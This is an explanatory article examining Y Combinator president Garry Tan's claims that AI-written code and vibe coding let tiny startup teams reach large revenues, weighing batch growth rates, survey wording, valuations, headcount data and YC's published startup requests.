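# Garry Tan on AI, vibe coding and small startup teams

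## Garry Tan, Y Combinator and vibe coding

Garry Tan is a Canadian-American venture capitalist and the president and chief executive of Y Combinator (YC), a San Francisco accelerator that invests in very young companies and coaches them through a short programme. Since March 2025 he has argued that because artificial intelligence (AI) can write most of the code, a handful of people can build a company that would once have needed dozens of engineers. He first relied on a survey in which about a quarter of the startups in one YC group reported that AI had written 95% of their code. By 2026 he was also arguing from his own experience, having returned to programming with the help of AI agents and published figures for how much more he produced.

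Tan was born in Winnipeg in 1981, started programming at 14 and earned a degree in computer systems engineering at Stanford. After working at Microsoft, he became the tenth employee of Palantir, a data-analysis company. According to Y Combinator's profile *Garry Tan*, he was a designer and engineering manager there and drew the company's logo. In 2008 he co-founded Posterous, a blogging platform, and took it through YC that summer. Twitter bought Posterous in 2012 for $20 million.

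By then Tan was already an investor. He had joined YC in 2011 as designer in residence and partner, and *Welcome Home, Garry Tan* (Ralston, 2022) credits him with building some of YC's core internal software, including Bookface, its private network for founders. Tan left in 2015 to focus on Initialized Capital, the investment firm he had started with Harj Taggar and Alexis Ohanian. Its first fund was $7 million, and in December 2021 the firm raised $700 million. Geoff Ralston, then YC's president, named Tan as his successor in August 2022, and Tan took over in January 2023.

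In an interview for Axios' *Garry Tan is the past and future of Y Combinator* (2022), Tan called himself "a believer in the hundreds", unlike some investors, who think that only ten or so startups a year end up mattering. Posterous went through YC in a group of about twenty companies, and the summer 2022 group was more than ten times that size.

### How Y Combinator works

Paul Graham, Jessica Livingston, Robert Tappan Morris and Trevor Blackwell founded Y Combinator in 2005. It has since funded more than 5,000 companies, including Airbnb, Stripe, Dropbox and Coinbase. Y Combinator's *Press & Media* page lists their combined value as over $800 billion in one place and over $600 billion in another.

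Startups go through YC in batches, groups that start and finish together. YC runs four batches a year and names each by season and year, so Winter 2025 is W25. Y Combinator's *What Happens at YC* describes a three-month programme that some startups enter before they have begun work and others enter a year or more after launching. YC partners lead groups of startups, hold group office hours every two weeks and meet founders one-on-one as often as the founders want. After about eleven weeks, the founders present their companies to selected investors and journalists at Demo Day.

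Tan (2024), in *Meet the YC Winter 2024 Batch*, reported that YC had picked 260 companies from over 27,000 applications, or fewer than one in a hundred. Results from a YC batch therefore come from a heavily selected group of founders, who also get money, advice and introductions that most startups never get.

Nathoo sets out YC's standard terms in *The Y Combinator Deal*. YC invests $500,000 in every company it accepts, through two contracts called safes. Under a safe, the investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company next sells shares at a set price. The first safe gives YC a fixed 7% of the company for $125,000. The second, for $375,000, sets no valuation but has a "most favoured nation" clause, which gives YC the best terms the company offers on any other safe between roughly the start of the batch and that share sale. In Nathoo's example, a founder next raises money at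 a valuation of $15 million, so YC's $375,000 becomes 2.5% of the company and its total stake is 9.5% before new investors dilute everyone. YC also has the right to buy into later rounds to maintain its stake, and it charges no fees.

### Growth figures and YC's interest in them

An eleven-week programme is too short for annual results, so the natural measure within a batch is weekly growth, the percentage by which a figure, usually revenue, rises from one week to the next. A company growing 5% a week is about 1.7 times its starting size after eleven weeks, and would be more than twelve times its starting size after a year if it kept going, which few companies do. The rate doesn't show how large a company was at the start, since going from $1,000 a week to $1,700 is the same growth as going from $100,000 to $170,000 in the same time.

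Founders and investors also constantly quote annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription revenue expressed as a yearly rate. A company that bills its subscribers $50,000 a month has an ARR of $600,000, even if it made its first sale last month and half of those subscribers are about to cancel. Revenue per employee, the usual measure for small teams, is yearly revenue divided by headcount. Using ARR instead of a full year's revenue can inflate this figure for a company that has only just started to grow.

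YC's partners are in a good position to know these numbers. They advise founders throughout the batch, and founders who want useful advice about sales have good reason to share their sales figures. But the startups are private companies with no general duty to publish accounts, so when Tan gives a growth rate for a whole batch, readers cannot recalculate it from company records or see how he treated startups with no revenue.

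Y Combinator says that companies in its programme often get their first 40 to 50 paying customers from within the YC community, and presents this as a benefit. It surely helps founders, but it also means that some of a batch's early revenue can come from other YC companies. Fast growth from a small base of friendly buyers is weaker evidence of wide demand than the same growth among strangers.

YC has a financial interest in how people read such figures. If investors value a company at $15 million, YC's fixed 7% is worth $1.05 million on paper; at $30 million it is worth $2.1 million. The gain comes through the 7%, because the $375,000 buys a smaller percentage as the price rises. YC also competes for founders, who have more reason to apply if they believe its companies grow quickly. A general belief that AI startups grow unusually fast helps YC with both valuations and recruiting. Any investor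 has much the same interest in its own portfolio. This is a reason to want outside evidence, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

Some of the figures first became public on YC's own podcast, Lightcone, where four of its partners talk about startups and technology. The regular hosts are Tan, Jared Friedman, Harj Taggar and Diana Hu. Taggar, who co-founded Initialized with Tan, joined YC in 2010 as the first partner from outside the founding group. He, Friedman and Hu are now YC's managing partners; Tan announced Hu's promotion on the Y Combinator blog in 2026. The first episode, on building AI startups, had about 555,000 views by November 2026. The hosts pick and advise many of the companies they discuss, so they can describe things an outside interviewer might not hear about. They are also less likely than an outsider to ask how someone arrived at a number.

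### Vibe coding and the tools behind it

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's AI work, coined the term "vibe coding" in a social media post in February 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied the text to his blog within days. Karpathy described a way of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He spoke his requests to an AI model inside a code editor, even trivial ones such as halving the padding on a sidebar, and accepted every change without reading it. When an error message appeared, he pasted it back in without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The program grew beyond what he could easily follow, but he thought this was good enough for throwaway weekend projects.

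In Karpathy's sense, vibe coding means programming with AI without reading the code. An engineer who has a model write nearly all of a program but reviews each line before it goes to customers is not vibe coding. People soon began using the term for almost any programming with AI, which caused a good deal of confusion. A survey that asks founders how much of their code AI wrote doesn't measure how much of that code a person checked, which matters more for whether the product will be reliable.

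The tools changed quickly over the same years. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, was a kind of autocomplete that used the code around the cursor to propose the next line or few lines, which the programmer accepted by pressing a key. In editors such as Cursor, the one Karpathy was using, the programmer described a change in ordinary language, and the model rewrote whole files, often several at once, and displayed the differences for approval. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both from 2025, need little supervision. An agent reads the project, edits it, runs the program and its tests, reads the errors and tries again until it finishes the task or gets stuck. The programmer may see only the result, instead of deciding on every few lines as with autocomplete. Tan's survey dates from early 2025, when editors like Cursor were in wide use and agents were only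 just appearing. His own coding and gstack, the set of instructions for agents that he published in March 2026, date from the later period, when agents were available.

YC's recent intake reflects the same change. *What Y Combinator Is Funding in 2026* (2026), by Pinggy, a company that sells networking tools to developers, classed 24 of 208 recent YC startups as developer and agent tooling. Many of them sell tools for supervising coding agents, whereas earlier products helped people write code. One, Agent FM, offers a group chat for steering several agents at once.

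### The AI share of YC batches

Most YC companies now also sell AI products. This is separate from how they write their software, since a startup can sell an AI product that its engineers wrote by hand, or use AI agents to build an ordinary booking system. The two are easy to confuse when Tan speaks of AI startups growing fast.

Several people have counted the AI startups in YC's batches. Szkutak (2023), in *Yeah, of course, YC’s winter class is oozing with AI companies*, and Palazzolo, in *What We Can Learn From AI Startups in Y Combinator’s Latest Batch*, both used YC's public directory. Tan gave a rough figure for Winter 2024. The highest count is from the research firm CB Insights, reported in Crowdfund Insider's *AI Infrastructure Trends and Y Combinator backed Startups Examined in New Report* (2026).

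| Batch | AI share | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | 34% (91 startups) | Szkutak, YC directory |
| Summer 2023 | over 60% (134 startups) | Palazzolo, YC directory |
| Winter 2024 | at least 50% of 260 | Tan, own estimate |
| Fall 2025 | 92% of more than 155 | CB Insights, AI at the core of the product |
| Summer 2026, with a few later entrants | 69.7% of 208 | Pinggy, AI-related tags in YC directory |

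The apparent fall in 2026 almost certainly comes from how companies are counted. Startups choose their own directory tags, and Pinggy warns that the tags miss companies whose products plainly depend on AI. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *I read all 236 companies in YC Summer 2026*, a post on the site of a Japanese AI consultancy, that the directory has separate tags for "AI" and "Artificial Intelligence", with 77 companies under the first and 76 under the second. Anyone who filtered on only one tag would conclude that AI made up a third of the batch.

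The early figures have problems too. Palazzolo put the share of AI companies in batches before Summer 2023 below 20%. That conflicts with Szkutak's 34% for the batch immediately before Summer 2023, though it is close to the 20% Szkutak found for generative AI alone. The exact path is therefore uncertain, but the share clearly rose, from roughly a third of a batch to nearly all of one in under three years.

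This limits what anyone can learn from a batch-wide growth rate. If 92% of the Fall 2025 companies had AI at the core, only about a dozen did not, which is too few for a comparison group. A difference in growth between that batch and an earlier one, such as a 2019 batch, might come from AI, but it might also come from tighter selection, a change in batch size or a better market for selling software.

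Hamamoto found a median of two people per company in Summer 2026, with 128 startups having one or two people and only two having eleven or more, and concluded that headcount is no longer a reason not to start. But YC takes many companies at or near their founding, when a team of two is normal with or without AI, so these figures also need careful interpretation. Tan's argument is about the later stage, when a company has customers and revenue and would once have started hiring.

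## March 2025: a survey of founders and a claim of record growth

On 5 March 2025 the Lightcone hosts released an episode, Y Combinator's *Vibe Coding Is The Future* (2025). They had surveyed the founders in the Winter 2025 batch about their tools and how their work was changing. A quarter of the founders said that AI had generated more than 95% of their codebase. Jared Friedman, not Tan, announced this result, which was later widely repeated.

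The question was "What percent of your code base do you estimate is AI generated?" Friedman took this to mean the share of characters generated by a model rather than typed by a person, excluding imported libraries. He didn't say whether the founders had read the question the same way.

The share of characters a model wrote is a poor measure of who did the difficult work. Suppose a founder writes 50 lines of pricing logic for an insurance policy, and a model writes 950 lines of forms, tests and page layout. The founder would truthfully answer that the model wrote 95% of the code. That answer also wouldn't show whether anyone had read the model's code.

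The hosts didn't say how many founders replied or whether anyone checked the estimates against the actual code. They also gave no figures for the other three quarters of founders, so the batch's average share of AI-generated code could be anywhere from about 24%, if the others wrote all their code by hand, to about 96%, if they all answered just under 95%.

Friedman stressed that these were highly technical people who a year earlier would have built their products from scratch. One or two were exceptions, including founders with degrees in maths and physics who had learned to program only after the AI tools arrived. The survey is therefore evidence about what capable programmers chose to do in early 2025, and provides little evidence about whether people who can't program could do the same.

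The founders' estimates of how much faster they worked varied widely. One, from a startup called Copycat, said three times as fast. Another, from Trainloop, said the speed-up had gone from tenfold to a hundredfold within the past month. Both were in the same batch and had access to the same tools, so either the gain depends heavily on the kind of work or founders are bad at estimating it, and probably both are true.

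### How the wording changed

Tan repeated the result to CNBC within days. LeadDev's *95% AI-written code?* (2025), an article for engineering managers, reported him as saying that a quarter of YC's current companies had used AI to write 95% or more of their code. This version presented the founders' estimates as fact. It also replaced a quarter of founders with a quarter of companies, and the two are equivalent only if exactly one founder answered for each startup.

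On 6 March TBPN Digest, which summarises interviews from a technology talk show, ran a headline about Garry Tan that began "95% of YC W25 code is LLM-generated". The headline applied the figure to the whole batch, while the article below it correctly limited it to roughly a quarter of the batch. The article did, however, give the figure as a share of lines of code rather than characters.

Tan also told CNBC that founders "don't need a team of 50 or 100 engineers", and by the end of the month Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) described ten engineers doing the work of 100. The survey result can't support this by itself, because typing code is only part of an engineer's job. If typing takes 30% of the week, making it instantaneous would still leave the other 70%, so the engineer would get through about 1.4 times as much work. A tenfold gain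 requires AI to speed up nearly everything else too, including debugging, which it did badly in March 2025.

### Debugging, scaling and Tan's test

Tan said that people still had to do the debugging, working out what the code was doing and where the logic had gone wrong. Friedman described having to give the model very detailed instructions, as if to someone in their first programming job. The alternative was to discard the code and ask for a new version, which makes sense when a model can rewrite a thousand lines in seconds. Some founders pasted their bugs into ChatGPT to use its reasoning models, which were better at debugging than the models most of them used in their code editors. One of the hosts thought the models' weakness at debugging might be gone within six months.

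They also distinguished getting a first product to customers from running it for millions of people. Tan's example was Twitter, which its founders built quickly with Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for web applications, and which became notorious for crashing as it grew. Tan had copied one of Twitter's tools, a job-queuing system called Starling, because he assumed its engineers knew what they were doing. Starling lost jobs, and he had to replace it. Diana Hu's example was Facebook, which started in PHP, a language she dislikes, and later needed specialist engineers to build a custom compiler because rewriting everything would have cost too much. She added that the survey showed current AI tools were poor at this sort of low-level engineering.

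Tan then asked whether a founder's 95% AI-written product would "fall over" if it had a hundred million users in one or two years. If it did, and the founder couldn't get into the details to fix it, he said, the company would have to hire someone who could.

The Winter 2025 companies passed the one-year mark in March 2026 and reach the two-year mark in March 2027. The test is hard to apply because hardly any startups reach a hundred million users, and most that fail do so because too few people want the product. We can't judge a company's code from its closing for lack of customers, or from its success after hiring specialist engineers to make up for the original system's weaknesses, as Facebook did. To judge the durability of AI-written code, we would need to know how often these products broke, what security problems they had and how much of the first version was still running, none of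 which can be learned from survival rates and valuations.

Most of the objections that LeadDev collected two weeks later repeated what the hosts had already conceded. Martin Reynolds of Harness, which sells software delivery tools, said the 95% figure left out the work of reviewing and debugging. Hugo Farinha of Virtuoso QA, a testing company, argued that engineers' value lies in architecture, performance, scaling and security, and that a product must develop well beyond its first version. Both men's companies sell products that are more useful if AI-written code needs a lot of checking, so they, like YC, have an interest in the debate.

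The disagreement is about when these problems matter. Tan's answer was that "you should be so lucky" to have them, since few startups get far enough to need serious systems engineering. This is a good answer for scaling, because a startup with no customers would be foolish to spend a year preparing for millions. It is a much weaker answer for security, because a company with twenty customers can already leak their data, and a founder who hasn't read the code may not know the data is exposed.

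### Growth of 10% a week

That March, Tan also said that the whole Winter 2025 batch was growing its revenue 10% a week and that this had "never happened before in early-stage venture". *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly* (Xodarap, 2025) quotes the CNBC report of his remarks.

Tan had already made a similar claim on the podcast. In Y Combinator's *AI Revolution*, from early 2025, he said that the Summer and Fall 2024 batches had each averaged 10% growth a week over twelve weeks, a rate that only the best one or two companies in a batch used to reach. TBPN Digest's *Garry Tan on YC's first Spring batch* (2025) gave 12% for Spring 2025, against roughly 10% for the four batches before it. In October 2025 Tan told Andrew Warner, of the interview site Mixergy, that batches now consistently grew 10 to 20% a week and that the old average was "probably close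 to two to four". In March 2026 Lobster Capital, which invests in YC companies, reported 14% for Winter 2026 in *YC's Record Breaking W26 Demo Day Recap*, but didn't attribute the figure to Tan.

An older episode has the most useful data because the amounts are in dollars. In Y Combinator's *Consumer is back, What’s getting funded now, The vibes immaculate*, recorded just after the Winter 2024 batch, the hosts added up the annual recurring revenue of every company in the batch. The total rose from $6 million in January to $20 million by Demo Day in April, which works out to growth of just under 10% a week.

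Small differences in weekly growth become large over a three-month batch. Revenue that grows 10% a week is about 3.5 times as large after 13 weeks. At 3% a week, the middle of Tan's old range, it is about 1.5 times as large.

| Reported | Batch | Growth per week | Multiple over 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Winter 2024 | 9.7%, worked out from total ARR | 3.3 |
| Early 2025 | Summer and Fall 2024 | 10% | 3.5 |
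| March 2025 | Winter 2025 | 10% | 3.5 |
| June 2025 | Spring 2025 | 12% | 4.4 |
| October 2025 | Batches of the past year or so | 10–20% | 3.5–10.7 |
| October 2025 | Earlier years, from Tan's memory | 2–4% | 1.3–1.7 |
| March 2026 | Winter 2026 | 14% | 5.5 |

Some of these figures conflict. If the Winter 2024 batch grew at nearly 10% a week, then YC had already seen the Winter 2025 rate a year earlier. Lobster Capital called 14% the fastest growth in YC's history, which can't be right if some batches had reached 15 or 20% by October 2025. TBPN Digest described its 12% as growth "over the program", but it almost certainly left out "per week", because 12% over the whole program would be less than 1% a week, much lower than the old average.

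Xodarap complained in September 2025 that Tan hadn't said which metric was growing, and suspected that he would have said "revenue" if he had meant it. Warner asked him directly the following month, and Tan confirmed that it was revenue. But startups use that word loosely. According to TBPN Digest, YC encourages founders to report contracted ARR, which counts customers who have signed but may not have started paying, and to add an asterisk if the customer can still opt out. Tan treats the asterisk as a matter of basic honesty. It is unclear whether the batch-wide growth rates include such contracts. If they do, a few large ones signed shortly before Demo Day could raise the rate considerably.

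A bigger problem is that growth "in aggregate" can be very different from the growth of a typical company. If one startup earns $100,000 a month and nine others earn $1,000 each, the group grows 11% in a week when the large one grows 12% and the others don't grow at all. Real batches can be just as lopsided. One Winter 2026 company had ARR of $27 million by Demo Day, more than the entire Winter 2024 batch had at the same stage. Tan told CNBC that the growth did not come from just the top one or two companies. He may well be right, but establishing that would require a median growth rate rather than an aggregate one.

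The growth rate also depends on how much revenue the companies started with. About 80% of the Winter 2024 companies began with none, compared with 62% in Winter 2020. That means about 50 of the 243 companies the hosts counted in the batch accounted for the $6 million it started with. Without any growth from those 50, the batch total would still have more than tripled if the other 190 or so reached an average ARR of about $72,000, or roughly $6,000 a month. First sales are real progress, but a batch that YC picks at an earlier stage starts from a smaller base, so it can show faster percentage growth without its companies selling more than their predecessors did.

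None of this disproves the growth, and $14 million of new ARR in three months is a good result for such young companies. The comparison with the past is much less certain, because it relies on Tan's memory that the average was "probably" 2 to 4%.

It's also doubtful that AI-written code is the main cause of the growth. In Y Combinator's *AI Revolution*, one of the hosts said that the startups with the most extraordinary growth were nearly all selling AI agents to businesses, and that large companies were under heavy pressure to adopt AI. Harj Taggar thought that founders who weren't especially good at sales could now win big contracts simply by having a product that worked. Tan told Warner much the same thing in October, saying that customers who once regarded better software as nice to have now saw a demonstration and wanted it immediately. Faster coding presumably helps a startup reach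 that demonstration sooner. But a company that wrote its AI agent entirely by hand would have met the same eager buyers, so the growth figures are weak support for the claim about small engineering teams.

### Valuations as an outside check

Xodarap, a user of the forum LessWrong, was thinking of founding a company and wanted to know whether AI had shortened the time it takes to sell one. YC's weekly revenue figures aren't public, so Xodarap used valuations instead. An AI model with web search looked up the valuation of every YC company in the years after the programme, and Xodarap adjusted the results for inflation, then checked the top companies and a random sample by hand. Because ChatGPT launched in late 2022, Xodarap treated batches from 2023 onwards as startups with access to generative AI.

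The newer companies had lower average valuations than older batches, at $13.3 million against $46.1 million two years after YC and $7.9 million against $13.3 million after one year. Xodarap puts more trust in the lists of the twenty most valuable companies, because large companies usually disclose their valuations and a few giants dominate any average. Only one company from 2023 or later made the two-year list (Tennr, at $605 million), and only one made the one-year list (Legora, at $675 million).

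The one-year list is stronger evidence than the two-year list. Companies from 2023 onwards made up 34% of those with one-year data, so a top twenty picked at random would include about seven of them, and would include one or none only about 0.3% of the time. They made up 16% of those with two-year data, so a random top twenty would include about three, and would include one or none roughly 15% of the time.

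Interest rates could explain much of the gap, as Xodarap acknowledges. Half of the companies on the two-year list went through YC between Winter 2019 and Winter 2021, and most of those on the one-year list did so between Winter 2019 and Summer 2021. Many of them were therefore raising money in 2021, when interest rates were low and investors were paying very high prices. YC's batches have also grown, which pulls down the average, and the best founders may now be going elsewhere. The data on small companies are also sparse. Lobster Capital gives $20 million as the standard valuation for a Winter 2023 company raising money around Demo Day. That is hard to reconcile with an average of $7.9 million a year later, unless many startups never raised on those terms or the web search missed the rounds they did raise.

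More fundamentally, this analysis is hard to use against Tan because it barely overlaps with the batches his claims are about, those from Summer 2024 onwards. By September 2025, only companies from Summer 2023 or earlier had been out of YC for two years, and only those from Summer 2024 or earlier for one. The coding tools also improved greatly between the two periods, as one reply to Xodarap pointed out. Xodarap had allowed for this by putting "yet" in the full title, and published the code and data, so anyone can repeat the comparison now that Winter 2025 has one-year results.

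Another reply pointed out that a valuation after two years is different from weekly revenue during a three-month programme. Both findings could be true. If AI makes software quicker to build, a startup may reach its first million in revenue sooner, but so may its competitors, and investors will pay less for a business that others can easily copy. That would help founders who want a profitable small company but hurt those hoping to sell for a billion dollars.

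Xodarap also looked at figures from two companies with data on many startups' finances. Stripe, a payments company and YC alumnus, found that AI companies were growing their revenue faster than others. Carta, which keeps share records for private companies, found that startups were taking longer to raise their first rounds and that the average deal had become smaller, although seed rounds had grown. Xodarap considered Carta's figures consistent with the valuation results, but they're a weak measure of growth because a startup that makes money early can delay raising investment. They also cover all startups, not only those working on AI.

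Stripe's data are closer to what Tan was describing because they measure revenue, and they make it more believable that AI startups were growing unusually fast. They are less useful for judging whether a whole YC batch was, because the three companies Stripe highlighted, Cursor, Lovable and Bolt, all made AI coding tools and none was backed by YC. Xodarap also notes a rumour that Cursor was spending more on serving its customers than they paid.

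## 2025 and 2026: forecasts of small companies with large revenues

Most of Tan's claims about small teams describe what he says YC companies have already done. Only one is a forecast with a date.

In March 2025 TechSpot reported that Tan said some startups were reaching annual revenue of $1 million to $10 million with fewer than ten people. He also told CNBC that "maybe" an engineer who couldn't get a job at Meta or Google could build a business making $10 million or $100 million a year with ten people, but he gave no date. Fortune's line about ten engineers doing the work of 100 came from the same interview.

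By October he was telling Andrew Warner that Y Combinator companies with 10 or 20 people "routinely" got to $10 million or $20 million a year in 10 or 20 months. In November he spoke at an event run by the venture capital firm Mayfield. Mayfield's *The New Math of Company Building with Garry Tan* (2025) paraphrases him as saying that AI startups were reaching $50 million ARR with 15 to 20 people, and that in the next two to three years, as models became two to ten times smarter, companies would go from zero to $100 million ARR in a single year with just ten. The article's opening line presents this forecast as already fulfilled, announcing that the ten-person, $100 million startup "is here".

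In an April 2026 Stanford lecture, *The AI Native Company* (2026), Tan said that a six-person team could reach $10 million in revenue. In August he spoke with Anish Acharya of the investment firm a16z. According to a Chinese account of their talk, Z Potentials' *YC总裁Garry Tan：不要追热点，AI让个人能力放大400倍* (2026), he described two or three people using hundreds of agents or instruction files to go from zero to $15 million in annual recurring revenue in about four months.

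| Date | Claim | Status | Revenue per employee | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $1–10 million a year, under ten people | Observed in some startups | At least $0.1–1.1 million | – |
| March 2025 | $10 or $100 million a year, ten people | Possibility | $1 or $10 million | No date |
| October 2025 | $10–20 million a year, 10–20 people, 10–20 months | Observed "routinely" | About $1 million | – |
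| November 2025 | $50 million ARR, 15–20 people | Observed | $2.5–3.3 million | – |
| November 2025 | Zero to $100 million ARR in a year, ten people | Forecast | $10 million | November 2027 to November 2028 |
| April 2026 | $10 million, six people | Possible now | $1.7 million | – |
| August 2026 | $15 million ARR, two or three people, about four months | Observed | $5–7.5 million | – |

Tan's figures for revenue per employee roughly triple between October and November 2025 and are lower again the following April. He was almost certainly describing different companies, perhaps good ones in October and the very best in November. The word "routinely" is also vague, since it could mean five companies or fifty.

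The October claim also requires growth to continue long after the YC programme ends. At 10% a week, the rate Tan gives for whole batches, revenue multiplies about 60 times in ten months. A company would need to start with annual revenue of around $160,000 to reach $10 million in that time.

His comparison with the past is weaker. According to Mayfield, he said that fifteen years ago a startup had to raise $100 million and hire 500 people to reach $20–30 million in revenue. That is $40,000 to $60,000 per employee, less than an engineer's salary, so such a company would be losing a lot of money, unlike a normal software business. At Stanford, Diana Hu said that some startups now made $1–2 million per employee and guessed that Salesforce made less than $100,000 per employee. Salesforce reported revenue of about $37.9 billion for the year to January 2025 and had about 76,000 employees, or roughly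 $500,000 each. By that figure, the startups make two to four times as much per employee as Salesforce, rather than the ten or more times that Hu suggested.

The November forecast isn't due yet. Because it is about ARR, a ten-person company could meet it with a single month of $8.3 million in subscriptions. The unnamed company in the August example would need nearly seven times its revenue to do so, though it could hire seven or eight more people without exceeding the forecast's headcount.

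### From cheaper code to smaller companies

Tan's argument starts with the cost of writing software. He told Warner that Claude reportedly wrote 95% of the code for Claude Code, and concluded that each engineer on that team was doing the work of 20 people. Like the claim about ten engineers, this estimate covers only writing code. But even a much smaller gain would let a startup delay hiring.

A startup that hires fewer people should need less money. In *A Conversation with Garry Tan* (2026), recorded at the SXSW festival that March, Tan described how founders used to need venture capital to hire an executive, who hired ten people, who then hired thousands. He called this "capital as a bludgeon" and thought it might be over. His interviewer, the investor Bill Gurley, asked what a highly automated company should do if an investor insisted on giving it $300 million. Tan replied that people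 should "boil the oceans", meaning take on far more ambitious work. Such work would give companies a reason to spend the money, which somewhat weakens the idea that they will raise less of it.

Cheaper software also makes smaller markets worth serving. Tan's favourite example is companies that install and repair heating and air conditioning. He told Warner that for every $100 such a firm earns, it spends about $1 on software and $5 or $6 on people who answer the phone and schedule visits. The startup Avoca sells AI customer support to these firms. If its product can do the phone work, Avoca can compete for the wage budget as well as the software budget, which makes its potential market six or seven times as large.

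Finally, Tan thinks customers want these products immediately. Casetext, a legal research company that went through YC over a decade ago, spent about ten years building a modest business before it gained early access to GPT-4. Its software could then turn thousands of pages of documents into a timeline, which might otherwise cost a law firm tens of thousands of dollars. In a demonstration, the software searched the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and could even find ironic jokes about the fraud. Lawyers who saw the demonstration wanted to buy the product right away.

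The last two steps explain why revenue might grow quickly, but not why the company would stay small. A startup that takes over phone work for thousands of heating firms may need many people to install the product, handle complaints and sell to new customers. Hu told the Stanford students that successful founders shadow workers or take a job in the industry they want to automate, then work closely with customers to build the product. Her examples were Salient, which makes voice agents for loan servicing, HappyRobot, which automates calls and scheduling in freight, and Reducto, which processes documents. She said such companies had gone from zero to at least $10 million in revenue within a year, but gave no headcounts.

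### Startup headcount and funding

Startups have become smaller, but by much less than Tan's examples suggest. A startup usually raises a seed round first, then larger rounds called Series A, B and so on. Carta reported in *Startup Headcount Is in a Deep Freeze Across All Sectors* that the average company raising a Series A in 2025 had 14 full-time employees, down from 22 in 2022. According to Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025*, average headcount at Series B fell from 53 to 45 between 2023 and 2025, and at Series D it fell by 29% to 131. The median seed company had four employees.

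Coding agents alone don't explain the timing of the fall in startup headcount. Angel Capital Association's *Is AI Reducing Startup Hiring?* cites Carta figures showing that average headcount at Series A software startups fell from 22 in 2022 to 15 in 2024. If the two series are comparable, most of the decline came before vibe coding was known. The association blames much of it on a shortage of funding, which forced founders to spend less. In *Is AI Actually Taking Startup Jobs Data From 2019 to 2024*, Carta's own analyst, Walker (2025), wrote in March 2025 that AI was a likely contributor but thought the general pressure to cut costs made its effect hard to isolate.

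Later hiring data are better evidence for AI's effect. Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* reports that monthly hires across startups fell from 74,000 in early 2022 to around 32,000 in mid-2025, while funding rose. Hiring and funding had usually moved together. A shortage of money can explain why hiring fell, but not why it stayed low after funding recovered. AI is a plausible reason, as is a lasting change in how much investors expect founders to spend.

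The claim about capital has less support. Learning News' *AI reshapes startup workforces with leaner, more productive teams*, which uses data from the workforce research firm Revelio Labs, found that Series A rounds had risen from about $160,000 per employee in 2020 to more than $320,000. Median headcount at these companies fell from 57 to 44 between 2020 and 2024. (Revelio's headcounts are much higher than Carta's, which include only full-time employees who hold shares.) Multiplying the amount per employee by the median headcount gives a rough estimate of $9 million per round in 2020 and $14 million more recently. *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?* also finds that startups have become smaller while their seed and Series A rounds have grown. AI seems to have reduced the number of people a startup hires without reducing the amount it raises.

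### Cursor, and the cost of models

Cursor, the AI code editor, is the best-documented case of very high revenue per employee. Four graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started it as a project in 2022. By December 2025 it had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue with 300 employees, according to *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

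That is about $3.3 million per employee, at the top of the range Tan had given the month before, and Cursor reached it at twenty times the revenue. This is strong evidence that an AI company can earn several times as much per person as an established software company, and some evidence that such companies don't stay tiny. Cursor grew from four people to 300 in about three years, and raised $2.3 billion in a single round that valued it at $29.3 billion. It would have had 100 employees at the $10 million per employee in Tan's forecast.

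Revenue per employee is likely to be highest just after a sudden jump in sales, before the company has hired more people. A team of ten that reaches $50 million in revenue may be unusually efficient or just behind on hiring. Tan's figures can't show which, because each covers a single point in time, and telling the difference would require following the same companies for several years.

These figures are also all revenue, so they leave out what the company pays for AI, which offsets some of the saving on staff. If five people run a business with $10 million in revenue and pay $6 million of it to their AI supplier, revenue per employee is $2 million, but only $800,000 per employee is left for wages, other costs and profit.

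In August 2026 Tan said that a founder who ran personal agents at full capacity might spend $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which he considered reasonable. If all ten people at a company with $100 million in revenue spent that much, the total would be at most 1% of revenue. The cost of serving customers, by contrast, rises with use, since an AI receptionist costs money for every call it answers. Gurley said at SXSW that once significant revenue comes in, larger startups try other models for perhaps 60% of their usage to improve performance and cut costs. Whether or not the rumour about Cursor's costs is true, a company can produce large revenue by selling AI below cost.

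### What YC has asked founders to build

YC also publishes its hopes for small teams in its Requests for Startups, lists of the kinds of company it would like to fund. Founders don't have to choose from them. Garfinkle (2024) reported in *What Y Combinator partner Dalton Caldwell is looking for* that the February 2024 list was the first since 2018 to cover several categories. Since 2025 YC has published the lists regularly and named the author of each request.

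The most extreme request appeared around 1 August 2025, in the Fall list. Hooda's *Y Combinator Requests for Startups, 2008–2026* gives its title as "The First 10-person, $100B Company". Aaron Epstein, a YC general partner, wrote it, not Tan. According to Sherry's *Here's What Y Combinator Is Looking For in AI Startups Right Now*, Epstein thought a small team could now create a company worth billions with no outside money beyond YC's standard $500,000. He expected the best of these companies to treat revenue per employee as their most important measure.

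Sherry's article at one point describes the goal as $100 billion in revenue. Epstein almost certainly meant a company worth $100 billion, which is what investors usually mean by "a $100 billion company". Investors valued Cursor at about 29 times its annualised revenue. At the same multiple, a ten-person company worth $100 billion would need $3.4 billion in revenue, or $340 million per employee. That is about 100 times Cursor's revenue per employee and 34 times Tan's forecast.

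Other requests assume that AI will let a small team take on big customers, or do work that clients now buy from law firms and agencies. The Summer 2025 entry comes from a reposted copy of Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, and the Winter 2027 entry comes from Y Combinator's own *Requests for Startups* page, which shows the latest list.

| List | Request | Author | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Full-stack AI Companies | Jared Friedman | Start an AI law firm instead of selling tools to law firms |
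| Fall 2025 | The First 10-person, $100B Company | Aaron Epstein | Build a huge company with a tiny team |
| Spring 2026 | AI-Native Agencies | Aaron Epstein | Use AI to do design or advertising work and sell the result |
| Spring 2026 | AI-Native Hedge Funds | Charlie Holtz of Conductor | Build a fund around AI agents from the start |
| Summer 2026 | AI-Native Service Companies | Gustaf Alströmer | Sell a completed service instead of software |
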